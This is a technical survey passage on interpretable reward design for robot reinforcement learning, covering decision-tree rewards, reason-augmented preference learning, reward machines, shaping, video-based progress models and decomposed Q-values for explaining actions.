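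One chase tree had 17 leaves, few enough to read in full. It recovered the altitude threshold of 50, below which the known reward became strongly negative, but not the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, as its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used features that played no part in the known reward. Bewley and colleagues could trace the low-altitude penalty back to the comparisons behind it. Forty-nine comparisons paired a run that entered the low-altitude leaf with one that entered the neighboring leaf, and in all of them the preferred run had avoided low altitude. Weights and neural network outputs do not normally come with such a record.

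Tests on single features don't work well when the input is an image, since no individual pixel means much. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) instead lets each branching point of the tree combine many inputs and send the state left or right with some probability. The reward is the average of all the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, so ordinary neural-network training can fit the whole tree with the Bradley–Terry loss. An engineer reads a decision by following only the most probable path.

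In Kalra and Brown's simplest test, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving its track. The comparisons came from random runs, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The tree's tests depended mostly on the pole's angle, and none captured the limits of the track. The policy trained on the tree's most probable path still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps from the usual start. When the cart started near the edge, the policy averaged 7.7 good steps, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural-network reward had the same fault, but an engineer could see the fault in the tree before training a policy. Seeing it was easier for Kalra and Brown because they already knew about the gap in the data.

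Larger trees perform well but are harder to read. In a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, a tree with up to four tests per path reached 93 per cent of the best possible return when the policy used only the most probable path, and 97 per cent when the policy used the average over all leaves. The neural network reached 98 per cent. But Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how this tree sorted its inputs.

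The trees lost more performance relative to a neural network on two Atari games. The best tree scored 29 on Breakout and 95 on Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for the network, where each score is the mean of the middle half of results. Both of those trees averaged over all their leaves. The best scores fell to 17 and 64 when the trees used only the most probable path, which is the readable version.

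### When the score follows the wrong thing

The driving and pole-balancing failures are examples of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behavior in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when the model is learning a reward. In the cup example, every trip that spilled less might also have been slower. The score could then reward slowness, and a policy trained on it might never reach the shelf.

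Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, giving the networks all the information needed to recover the true reward. The table shows how often each learned reward correctly predicted comparisons left out of training, and how often policies trained on that reward succeeded.

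| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor policy training didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, the reward had learned the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them. Almost all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where both measures rank runs alike, but the signed difference keeps improving as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head.

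The comparisons left out of training couldn't reveal this, because they came from the same kinds of runs. Training a policy to maximize the score leads it into situations the comparisons never covered. When Tien and colleagues removed features unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, performance improved drastically. A short list of well-chosen features therefore protects against some of this confusion, if someone knows which features to leave out.

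### Asking people for their reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a system that adds a stated reason to each comparison. For example, a person might prefer a run "because it avoids collisions". A fixed language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the task description into another, θ. A trained network turns the trajectory into a third list, φ, and the trajectory's score is the dot product φ·θ.

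ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ_reason + φ_rest, where φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

The score splits in the same way, and training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the reason's share alone. The strict version also penalizes any difference between the two runs in the rest of the score. A looser version only pushes the reason's share to account for more of the score difference than the rest does. Another penalty keeps the reason's share from making up the whole score.

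The reason's share is φ·ψ multiplied by (ψ·θ / ψ·ψ). The reason acts as a named term whose weight depends on how closely the language model relates it to the task.

The main test used simulated scenes with two cubes, and the robot always had to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red in picking tasks and always blue in placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often each reward still gave the right run the higher score.

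| Training method | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Comparisons only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, plus a separate score for the reason | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |

In the third row, adding a separate score for size barely helped, because the overall score could still use color. ReCouPLe did better because it required the reason to explain the preference. It also benefited from the task design, since size was the only explanation that fit both tasks. If the larger cube had been red in both, a score along the "size" direction could have measured redness instead.

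With camera images instead of numerical states, the model trained on comparisons alone was correct on only 16.7 per cent of color-swapped picking pairs, while the strict version was correct on 70.7 per cent. With four tasks, the strict version reached at least 96 per cent on every one. But with four tasks and numerical states, it scored 86.0 per cent on pulling, below the 90.7 per cent from comparisons alone.

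People wouldn't have to explain every choice, since accuracy on picking was still 78.3 per cent when the researchers kept only a quarter of the reasons. Rewording the reasons in 16 ways raised accuracy slightly, to 86.7 per cent.

However, a program, not people, generated the preferences in these experiments. In the main cube tests, its reason was always that the cube was larger. In a second set of tasks, it drew each reason from the known parts of the true reward, favoring those that contributed most to the difference in reward. There ReCouPLe raised accuracy on an unseen task from 54.7 to 66.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Real annotators may give vague or mistaken reasons, and a mistaken reason would train the score to follow the wrong feature.

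### CoRe: written terms plus a learned score

Some criteria are hard to put into code, such as whether a cloth looks neatly folded. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini writes ordinary reward terms for the criteria that can be coded, and a neural network learns to score the rest from images. To train the network, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of short videos in place of a person. The system limits the coded part and the learned score to between −0.5 and 0.5 each, then adds them.

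CoRe also uses the video judgements to choose among the written programs, keeping the one that matches the most judgements. This avoids training a policy for each candidate. Eureka instead chooses by the task metric, which in a hammering task can favor a robot that hits the nail with the hammer's handle. The video judgements are fairly noisy. Gemini picked the video with more progress in 51.5 per cent of pairs, picked the wrong one in 15.0 per cent and gave no preference in the rest.

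The table compares the two parts alone and together. The average covers seven tasks with rigid or hinged objects. In Pass Water, a robot moves a glass to a mark without spilling, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Average success | Hammering | Pass Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms only | 83.4% | 54.0% | −35.8 |
| Learned score only | 59.0% | 49.3% | −33.2 |
| CoRe | 99.0% | 98.0% | −30.0 |
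| Benchmark's own dense reward | 99.3% | 97.3% | −18.3 |

Each part supplies something the other lacks. But on Pass Water, the task most like carrying the cup, the benchmark's own reward did much better than the two parts combined.

Ni and colleagues don't report how much of the total comes from the written terms. The limits suggest an even split, since each part can vary by 1, but a printed program for sweeping a cube into a hole shows how misleading that can be. The program adds two terms:

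- cube near the hole: exp(−d/0.5) − 0.5, where d is the distance from the cube to the hole
- hand near the cube: exp(−h/1.0) − 0.5, where h is the distance from the hand to the cube

If distances are in metres and the hand is 5 centimetres from the cube, the hand term is about 0.45. The cube term reaches 0.05 when the cube is still 30 centimetres from the hole, which brings the written part to its limit of 0.5. If the system applies the limit to this program as described, only the learned score can reward pushing the cube the last 30 centimetres.

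An engineer reading the code would see a sensible term for bringing the cube to the hole and might assume it guides the whole movement. Logging the written part's value after the limit is applied, next to the learned score, would show where that value stops changing.

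## Dividing the reward by stage of the task

Throughout the run, CoRe's sweeping program rewards the robot for having its hand near the cube, although this matters mostly at the start. A reward divided by stage could give credit for reaching the cube first and for moving it afterwards. It needs a list of stages, a detector that identifies the current stage, and a reward for each stage. Engineers can write all three, or language models and neural networks can supply them.

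### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow names an event that moves the task on and the reward for it. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, build events from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the gripper holds the cup". At each step t, the machine looks up a new stage and a reward:

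u_t = δ_u(u_{t−1}, ω_t)

r_t = δ_r(u_{t−1}, ω_t)

Here u_{t−1} is the stage before the step, and ω_t is the set of propositions that are now true. A machine for the cup-carrying arm could have three stages and two endings:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | the gripper lifts the cup | Carry | +1 |
| Carry | the cup reaches the shelf | Place | +1 |
| Carry | the gripper loses the cup | Fetch | −1 |
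| Place | the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper is open | Delivered (end) | +5 |
| Any of the three | more than 10 millilitres are lost | Failed (end) | 0 |

If none of the listed events happens, the machine stays in the same stage and gives no reward. An engineer can trace every reward to one row and use a log of the stages to see where a failed run stopped.

The machine also works as a memory. Suppose the arm has to pass the cup under a scanner before shelving it. The cup's position doesn't show whether it has been scanned, but the current stage does, so the policy receives the stage along with the robot's state.

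The −1 for losing the cup cancels most of the reward the arm could collect by repeatedly picking it up and letting go. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty ten steps after the pickup counts for only 0.90, so each loop is still worth about 0.10.

### Rewarding progress within a stage

Potential-based shaping closes this loophole, and it can also reward small steps within a stage. The designer defines a progress function, Φ, and pays

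γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If Φ is 0 in Fetch and 1 in Carry, the robot receives a reward of 0.99 for lifting the cup, −0.01 for each step of holding it, and −1 for dropping it. With discounting, these rewards sum to zero. Over any run, the rewards cancel except for the terms from Φ at the start and the discounted Φ at the end, so the robot cannot gain reward by cycling between stages.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the stage list, the detector and the progress function in one program. Total progress is the number of completed stages plus the progress within the current one. The robot also gets a bonus for success. On two hard simulated tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, this method succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less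 than 15 per cent of the time.

They printed one program in full, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. Its stages have sensible names, but the formulas contain several mistakes. Progress in "move to object" stays at zero until the object itself moves, so the robot earns nothing for approaching it. Progress in "grasp object" measures the gripper's height, so the robot can earn progress by raising an empty gripper. When the object reaches the goal, total progress drops from more than 2 to 1.

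Shaping makes such mistakes less damaging. Zhang and colleagues give the standard proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a poor progress function should mainly slow learning down. They also tried using the progress value itself as the reward at every step. The robot's reward kept rising, but its success rate rose at first and then fell. One possible reason is that the printed program would give more than 2 per step for holding the object just short of the goal and only 1 for getting it there.

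### Learning what the symbols mean

A reward machine needs a way to check whether its propositions are true. In a simulator, a few lines of code can usually check whether the gripper holds the cup, but this is much harder from camera images. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on labeled recordings of runs to recognize propositions. An engineer can then combine these propositions into any reward machine without writing new detection code.

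This network shows when a proposition is true, but not how close the robot is to making it true. For each proposition and its opposite, another network estimates this closeness. The system combines the estimates by taking the lowest for "and" and the highest for "or". If the cup scores 0.8 for being at the shelf and 0.3 for being upright, "at the shelf and upright" scores 0.3. With five propositions, the system can combine ten estimates to score more than four billion logically different conditions.

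The shortcut can produce wrong estimates. In a gridworld of coloured shapes, an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle would score well for both "red" and "triangle", even if the only red triangle was far away. The estimates enter the reward through shaping, so these errors should also mostly affect how fast the agent learns.

Li and colleagues tested the system on four gridworld tasks and on three tasks for a simulated robot with drawers and boxes. They steered the robot by hand to record its training data, and no recorded run involved more than one box. The robot still learned to pick up three boxes in order. On the task of holding up the red box for as long as possible, its average return was 1,538, while the best recorded run reached 736. It was less reliable at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, with an average of 0.61 out of 1.

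A network that learned to predict the reward for each whole task scored zero on all three box tasks. Policies trained on its predictions received high predicted rewards but almost no real reward. Removing the closeness estimates from Li and colleagues' system also reduced its score to zero, because a robot moving at random almost never opens a drawer and lifts a box.

The system still needed hand-written code in these experiments, because a program with access to the simulator supplied the labels. On a real robot, people would probably have to label the runs, and they would make some mistakes.

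### Choosing subtasks and carrying them out

An instruction for a long task can concern the order of the stages or the way the robot performs each one. "Shelve all the cups before the plates" is about order. "Keep away from the laptop while carrying a full cup" is about performance. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write a separate reward for each:

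r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask)

r_L(state, current subtask, action)

One policy learns from r_H to choose subtasks, and another learns from r_L to carry them out. The system adds both rewards to the existing rewards for completing the task and its subtasks.

Qian and colleagues compared this with a flat reward, which depends only on the state and action. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for three simulated settings. In a rescue task, the robot had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when handling eggs. In a kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the instructions as well as possible.

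| Setting | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The rescue and household comparisons are somewhat unfair to flat rewards, which had no access to the previous subtask and so could not express either instruction about order. GPT-4o often invented a variable for it, and the code failed. Adding the previous subtask to the state, as a reward machine does with its stage, might have removed much of the difference. The kitchen result is better evidence because a flat reward could express the chopping order there, but only one candidate did so correctly.

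The percentages also leave out policies that failed the task. If each candidate counts once, the figures imply that 13 of the 24 separate-reward candidates completed the rescue task, and nine of the 24 both completed it and followed every instruction.

The robot avoided the stool less well with the flat rewards than with no instruction. GPT-4o's code penalized being near the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, not on the way there. A condition like "while carrying an egg" is easy to write when the reward takes the current subtask as an input, but awkward when the code has to infer the subtask from positions.

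Thirty people then watched videos from the rescue and kitchen settings without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the chopping order at 4.47 with separate rewards and 1.70 with flat ones. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar for the two methods, which makes sense because the state already shows whether the robot is carrying something.

### Named terms within each stage

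*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) combines stages with named terms, so an engineer can check which term is failing in which stage. GPT-4o splits a task for two robots into a series of lessons. For two arms lifting a pot, the lessons might be to approach the handles, grip them, lift slightly and then lift fully. GPT-4o writes a reward with named terms for each lesson, and each new policy starts from the previous one. The stages divide the training rather than a single attempt at the task, so *CRAFT* needs no detector to switch rewards while the robots are moving.

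After each lesson, a vision-language model, which takes images and text, uses pictures and measurements from the run to judge whether the robot has succeeded. If it has failed, the model receives plots of each reward term over training and suggests changes to the reward.

In one lesson, the arms never raised the pot by the required 5 centimetres. In the plots, the lifting term appeared too weak compared with the term for keeping the pot level. GPT-4o raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200, halved the balance weight from 2 to 1, and stopped squaring the height, and the revised reward worked. The last change mattered most because it increased the lifting term at 5 centimetres by a factor of 20, while the new weight increased it by a factor of 2.5. With the height in metres, the two changes together raised the term from 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 to 200 × 0.05 = 10.

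Choi and colleagues ran each method five times on three simulated tasks and averaged the best three runs. "Final reward only" means training on *CRAFT*'s finished reward from the start.

| Task | Eureka | Final reward only | *CRAFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-legged robots pass through a gate | 83% | 15% | 78% |
| One robot balances a seesaw while another climbs it | 15% | 25% | 59% |
| Two arms lift a pot | 41% | 8% | 95% |

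The lessons clearly helped on the last two tasks. The final reward's low scores may have another explanation, though, because that reward comes after lessons that have already taught skills such as gripping. Leaving out the two worst runs makes *CRAFT* look more reliable than it is, since two of its five seesaw runs never succeeded. On real four-legged robots, the gate policy worked in 13 of 20 attempts.

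The vision-language model judged 30 of 35 final runs correctly, and all five errors were successes that it called failures. Such errors are the safer kind here because they only lead to more training. The model relied more on the measurements than on the pictures, so it might miss a fault that the measurements leave out.

### Progress readings from video

A robot in an unfamiliar house may have no such measurements. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VLLR, which estimates progress from camera images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists the stages of the task from the instruction and a description of the rooms and objects. Nova Pro, a vision-language model, then compares the latest two observations with this list and rates overall progress from 0 to 1.

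Like *SUN*, VLLR pays only when progress exceeds the highest level so far:

reward = new highest reading − old highest reading

Suppose the arm is steadily carrying the cup, but on the second reading the model mistakes another cup on the shelf for the one in the gripper.

| Reading | Highest so far | Reward | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 (false) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
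| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

The false reading produces most of the reward, and the real progress that follows produces none. After the run, VLLR compares each reading with the median of its neighbours and discards any that exceeds it by more than 1 divided by the number of stages. Here the median of the other three readings is 0.4, so VLLR discards the 0.9 reading because it exceeds the median by 0.5, which is above the limit of one third.

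The correction works only for brief errors. If the model mistook the other cup for the target during most of the run, the median would be wrong too. The rule also never subtracts reward, so an arm that dropped the cup after the last reading would keep everything it had earned, whereas the reward machine would subtract 1 for the drop.

Querying Nova Pro at every step is slow, so VLLR uses the progress reward only for the first 200,000 of up to 50 million training steps. During these steps, it trains a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. The policy then learns from task success and from a small reward for self-certainty, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. Self-certainty is easy to calculate but gives little information about the task, because the policy can concentrate its probability on the wrong actions.

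Yong and colleagues tested VLLR in simulated houses. When the task was to find an object and pick it up, training on success alone gave a success rate of 65.2 per cent. Adding the progress readings alone raised this to 68.0, self-certainty alone to 69.2, and both together to 70.7. The progress readings had a larger effect on a score that also penalizes long routes, which rose from 54.7 to 63.8. When the task was to find something with a given use, such as a place to sit, the progress readings raised the success rate from 79.7 to 89.0 per cent.

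### Learning stages from labelled videos

VLLR uses a general model that was not trained on the task, whereas REDS learns from successful videos in which a person or program has marked the current stage. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses the stage number as a rough reward, so a frame from stage three should score higher than one from stage two. A neural network learns to match this pattern, ignoring differences in scale. A further penalty pushes the network to score later frames in a demonstration higher than earlier ones, so the robot also gets guidance within a stage.

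The network learns to match video clips with written descriptions of the stages. While the robot trains, the system picks the description that best fits the recent images and calculates the reward for that stage. An inspector can therefore check the chosen stage against the video. Scores learned from preference axes may also jump between stages, as they did in the table-setting run, but they don't name the stage.

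Successful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so Kim and colleagues also trained the network on runs from partly trained robots. If a clip matches its stage description too poorly, the system marks the stage as failed and labels the rest of the run as that stage. The robot then gets no credit for appearing to reach later stages.

In a test of REDS, a real robot arm was trained to attach a table leg by picking it up, inserting it and screwing it in. After 150 practice runs, the average number of completed stages rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With DrS, an earlier method that needed a person to identify the stages during training, the average rose only from 1.05 to 1.10. Each average comes from 20 attempts.

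Kim and colleagues also measured how well the learned reward matched reference rewards on new runs. Their distance measure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 with the marked stages on the table leg, but only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the benchmark's hand-written rewards on four simulated tasks. REDS still trained policies better than the hand-written reward on some simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, so a reward can be useful without resembling an engineer's. REDS had trouble with small movements, such as turning the leg to screw it in, and people still have to define the stages.

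### General-purpose reward models

Some newer systems try to score any manipulation task from a video and a written instruction. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, the model estimates progress and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt.

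Robometer labels progress in a successful run as the share of the run's time that has passed. This doesn't work for failed runs, so it learns from those by comparing them with successful ones. It also learns from videos played partly in reverse, which look like a robot undoing its work.

The first measure in the table is how steadily scores rise during successful runs. The second is how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. For both measures, 1 is perfect.

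| Training | Rising scores | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons without failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking measure doubled while the first measure barely changed. Checking only for rising scores would have missed this improvement, just as it failed to expose the dummy scorer that tracked elapsed time.

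Robometer also helped train a real arm. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent after at most 45 minutes of practice. It reached 55 per cent with RoboReward, an earlier model that often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. For a two-stage task, a vision-language model listed the stages, and Robometer's estimate of completion determined when the robot moved to the next one. Success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

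Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate models from the same starting point. One chooses which of two frames is closer to the goal, one rates progress in steps of 0.1, and one judges whether the task is complete. The progress labels again come from elapsed time, so a two-second pause by the robot is labeled as progress.

The progress model's average error on new frames fell from 0.378 before training to 0.302 after. This is still high, since always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames, like the training frames, are spread evenly over the 11 possible ratings. A constant answer would be useless for training a robot, but the model's ratings did help. In simulation, they raised a policy's success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 57.4 for Robometer and 60.7 for the simulator's own reward. Wu and colleagues trained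 only one policy per method, so the small gap between the progress model and Robometer could easily be due to chance. Adding the outputs of all three models gave 55.3 per cent, no better than the original policy.

The gains were larger on real robots, where the progress ratings determined which recorded runs the robot should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 38 to 57 per cent for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl. For pulling a tissue from its box, it rose from 8 to 88 per cent, but reached 95 per cent with ratings from the model before training.

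### Inspecting a single progress score

An engineer can test a progress score without knowing how the model calculates it. The score should fall when the robot drops the object, stay low when the instruction describes a different task, and separate successes from failures. In one video from Liang and colleagues, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder. Robometer's score fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. Robometer also estimates completion separately, so an engineer can look for runs that show high progress but never finish, in which the robot may be hovering near the goal.

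These tests can show that a score is wrong, but usually not why. For the cup, a score of 0.6 could mean that the arm has carried a full cup most of the way or has reached the shelf with a half-empty one. Wu and colleagues trained their progress model to write out its reasoning before giving a rating, but in use it returns only the number. Even a written explanation might not give the real reason for the rating.

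Some faults are also invisible to a camera. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot measure contact forces or how secure a grip is until the effects become visible. If the arm squeezes the cup too hard, the score may keep rising until the cup cracks. With a written reward, an engineer who has a force sensor can add a term for grip force and choose its weight. Changing Robometer's score would take new training videos, and it would be hard to predict what else they would change.

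## Explaining an action by its expected reward from each term

A log of named terms records the reward a robot received at each step, but the policy chooses actions for the return that follows them. Suppose the cup-carrying arm stops briefly before turning toward the shelf. The log for that step shows no progress, no spill and a small penalty for effort, and continuing to move would have scored more on that step. The arm stopped because water would otherwise have spilled during the turn half a second later, but the log doesn't show that spill because stopping prevented it.

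Explaining an action therefore requires the future reward expected from each term, both for the action the robot chose and for the ones it didn't. Component Q-values give these expected rewards.

### Splitting a Q-value into components

Putting the weighted sum of terms into the definition of a Q-value gives

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i R_i(s_t, a_t) ]

= Σ_i w_i E[ Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t, a_t) ]

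= Σ_i w_i Q_i^π(s,a)

The third line relies on linearity of expectation, which means the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the terms affect one another, as progress and spill do. But the average E for each term must cover the same possible futures, in which the robot takes action a and then follows policy π, and must use the same discount rate.

A learning algorithm can estimate the components while it trains the policy. After each step it moves Q_i(s,a) toward

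R_i(s,a) + γ Q_i(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The choice of a′ determines which policy the component describes.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent estimates a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates Q-values using the action the whole agent actually takes next. The result is suboptimal if they use ordinary Q-learning, because each subagent's update then uses the next action that is best for that subagent alone. The same method can split one robot's Q-values by reward term, with each term treated as a subagent.

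### When each term has its own future

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used the suboptimal rule. They wanted faster learning, and a component that depends on only a few features is easier to learn than the full Q-value. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate component for each pellet, fruit and ghost, their system scored 25,304 points. A human scored 15,693, and a standard method given similarly processed images scored 2,423, although van Seijen and colleagues had also built a good deal of knowledge about the game into their system.

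The basic version of the architecture gives poor explanations. For the cup, it would calculate the progress component as if the arm will rush from now on, the spill component as if the arm will hold the cup still, and the effort component as if the arm will rest. If these come to 9, 0 and −0.5, the total is 8.5, which no single trip can earn.

This error can also change what the robot does. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two goals, where reaching either one ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going to a goal is worth 1. Waiting appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each component's estimate assumes the agent will reach that component's goal on the next step, so the agent waits forever. If the goals are worth the same, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5.

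*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure in Cliffworld, a small gridworld with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. An agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into the wall beside it. Taking the treasure ends the run, and the agent's component values predicted that every other move would lead to both the treasure and some gold. The agent never collected either. An engineer could find the fault by reading the component values, but they were wrong as a forecast of what the agent would collect.

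Juozapaitis and colleagues instead set a′ to the action with the highest total across all terms, and use that action to update every component. They call this drQ. The rule came from earlier work on teams of agents, and they gave the first proof that it leads each component to its correct value. The proof only covers algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, not the neural networks that robots normally need.

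The table compares the rules. The random version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture is the one van Seijen and colleagues used for Ms. Pac-Man.

| Method | Next action in the update | Policy the components describe |
|---|---|---|
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | the action the agent actually takes next | the training policy, including random exploration |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture, basic version | the best action for that term alone | a different policy for each term |
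| Hybrid Reward Architecture, random version | an average over all actions | a policy that acts at random |
| drQ | the action with the highest total | the policy the robot will use |

The random version's components add up exactly because they all assume the same policy, but a correct sum is not enough, since the agent never follows that policy. Laroche and colleagues found that such values exaggerate danger, because an agent moving at random would often run into it. A spill component calculated this way would predict a large penalty for almost any movement of a full cup.

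Sarsa has a milder form of the same problem. If an arm takes a random action in one step out of ten during training, its spill component includes accidents that won't happen once exploration stops. This made little difference in Cliffworld, where the Sarsa and drQ components both ended up very close to the true values. The difference could be much greater with a full cup, because one random jerk can cause a large spill.

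Component Q-values can also speed up learning. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, estimates which parts of an action affect which reward terms. A navigation term, for example, may depend only on how the robot moves its base, so the algorithm can ignore the arm when it learns that term's Q-value.

### Comparing two actions

Suppose the arm has just lifted the cup and can carry it slowly or fast. The table gives invented component Q-values, already multiplied by their weights.

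| Term | Slow | Fast | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Spill | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Effort | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 0.5 | +3.5 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Its positive numbers are reasons for the slow carry and its negative numbers are reasons against it. For a human-robot collaboration task, Saulières describes a similar chart that compares two actions related to the robot's speed across four terms.

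With three terms a reader can take in the whole column, but a walking robot may have twelve or more. A minimal sufficient explanation picks out the differences that settle the choice. It has two parts:

d = total size of the negative differences

MSX+ = the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d

v = the sum of MSX+ without its smallest member

MSX− = the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v

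For the cup, d is 3. The spill difference of 6 is greater than 3, so MSX+ contains only spill. Removing spill leaves v = 0, and the progress difference exceeds that, so MSX− contains only progress. The arm carries the cup slowly because the expected reduction in spilling outweighs the expected loss of progress. The explanation leaves out effort, which also favors the slow carry but doesn't affect the outcome.

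MSX− is useful when MSX+ has several members, because it shows which disadvantages make all of them necessary. Erwig, Fern and colleagues used an earlier form of the explanation, without MSX−, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent collected fruit in a gridworld while avoiding lightning, and its reward had one term for each of eight fruits and one for lightning strikes. In one state, moving right had disadvantages totalling 0.20 compared with moving up, so the explanation needed the three largest advantages, all from fruits, which totalled 0.22. Across all pairs of actions, most explanations needed only one term.

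Minimal explanations are short partly because of how the designer divided the reward. If the cup's reward had separate spill terms for lifting, carrying and placing, each with an advantage of 2, the minimal explanation would need two of them and omit the third, even though all three concern the same water.

The explanation depends on the alternative too. Suppose leaving the cup on the table has an expected return of 0 from every term. Compared with that, the slow carry gains 6 from progress and loses 1 each from spill and effort, so progress explains the choice. Both explanations of the slow carry are correct, because each compares it with a different alternative.

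Neither version shows when the robot will receive the reward. A spill component of −7 could mean one large spill at the first turn or a steady drip all the way to the shelf. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component by time step, which would distinguish the two cases.

All these explanations also depend on accurate estimates. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that a Lunar Lander agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture had large positive value estimates for terms that could only give penalties. They traced the error to the optimizer, which produced small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplified. The wrong sign would have been almost impossible to notice in a single Q-value for the total reward. MacGlashan and colleagues use separate estimates for each term mainly to find this kind of fault. Their method,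 SAC-D, handles the continuous actions that most robots use.

### Explaining where a robot grasps or lands

A single robot action is often too small to be worth explaining. One set of motor torques barely changes the path of a cup, and a movement to the left does not show which of several objects the arm is heading for. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore made each action a complete movement, such as picking something up, aimed at one pixel of an overhead image.

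In their grasping task, a simulated UR5e arm with a suction gripper faced at least seven cubes and bowls. It had to pick up the cubes, preferring colors nearer the purple end of the rainbow. A shape term gave 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and a color term gave up to 1 depending on the color's place in the rainbow. In the landing task, a simulated flying robot had to choose a spot that was flat to within 5 degrees and not gray. Each requirement had its own term.

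For each term, a neural network assigns every pixel a Q-value, which estimates the reward from that term if the system acts there. The system adds the two maps of Q-values and acts at the pixel with the highest total. It also chooses actions by this total when updating the networks, as drQ does, so both maps describe the same policy.

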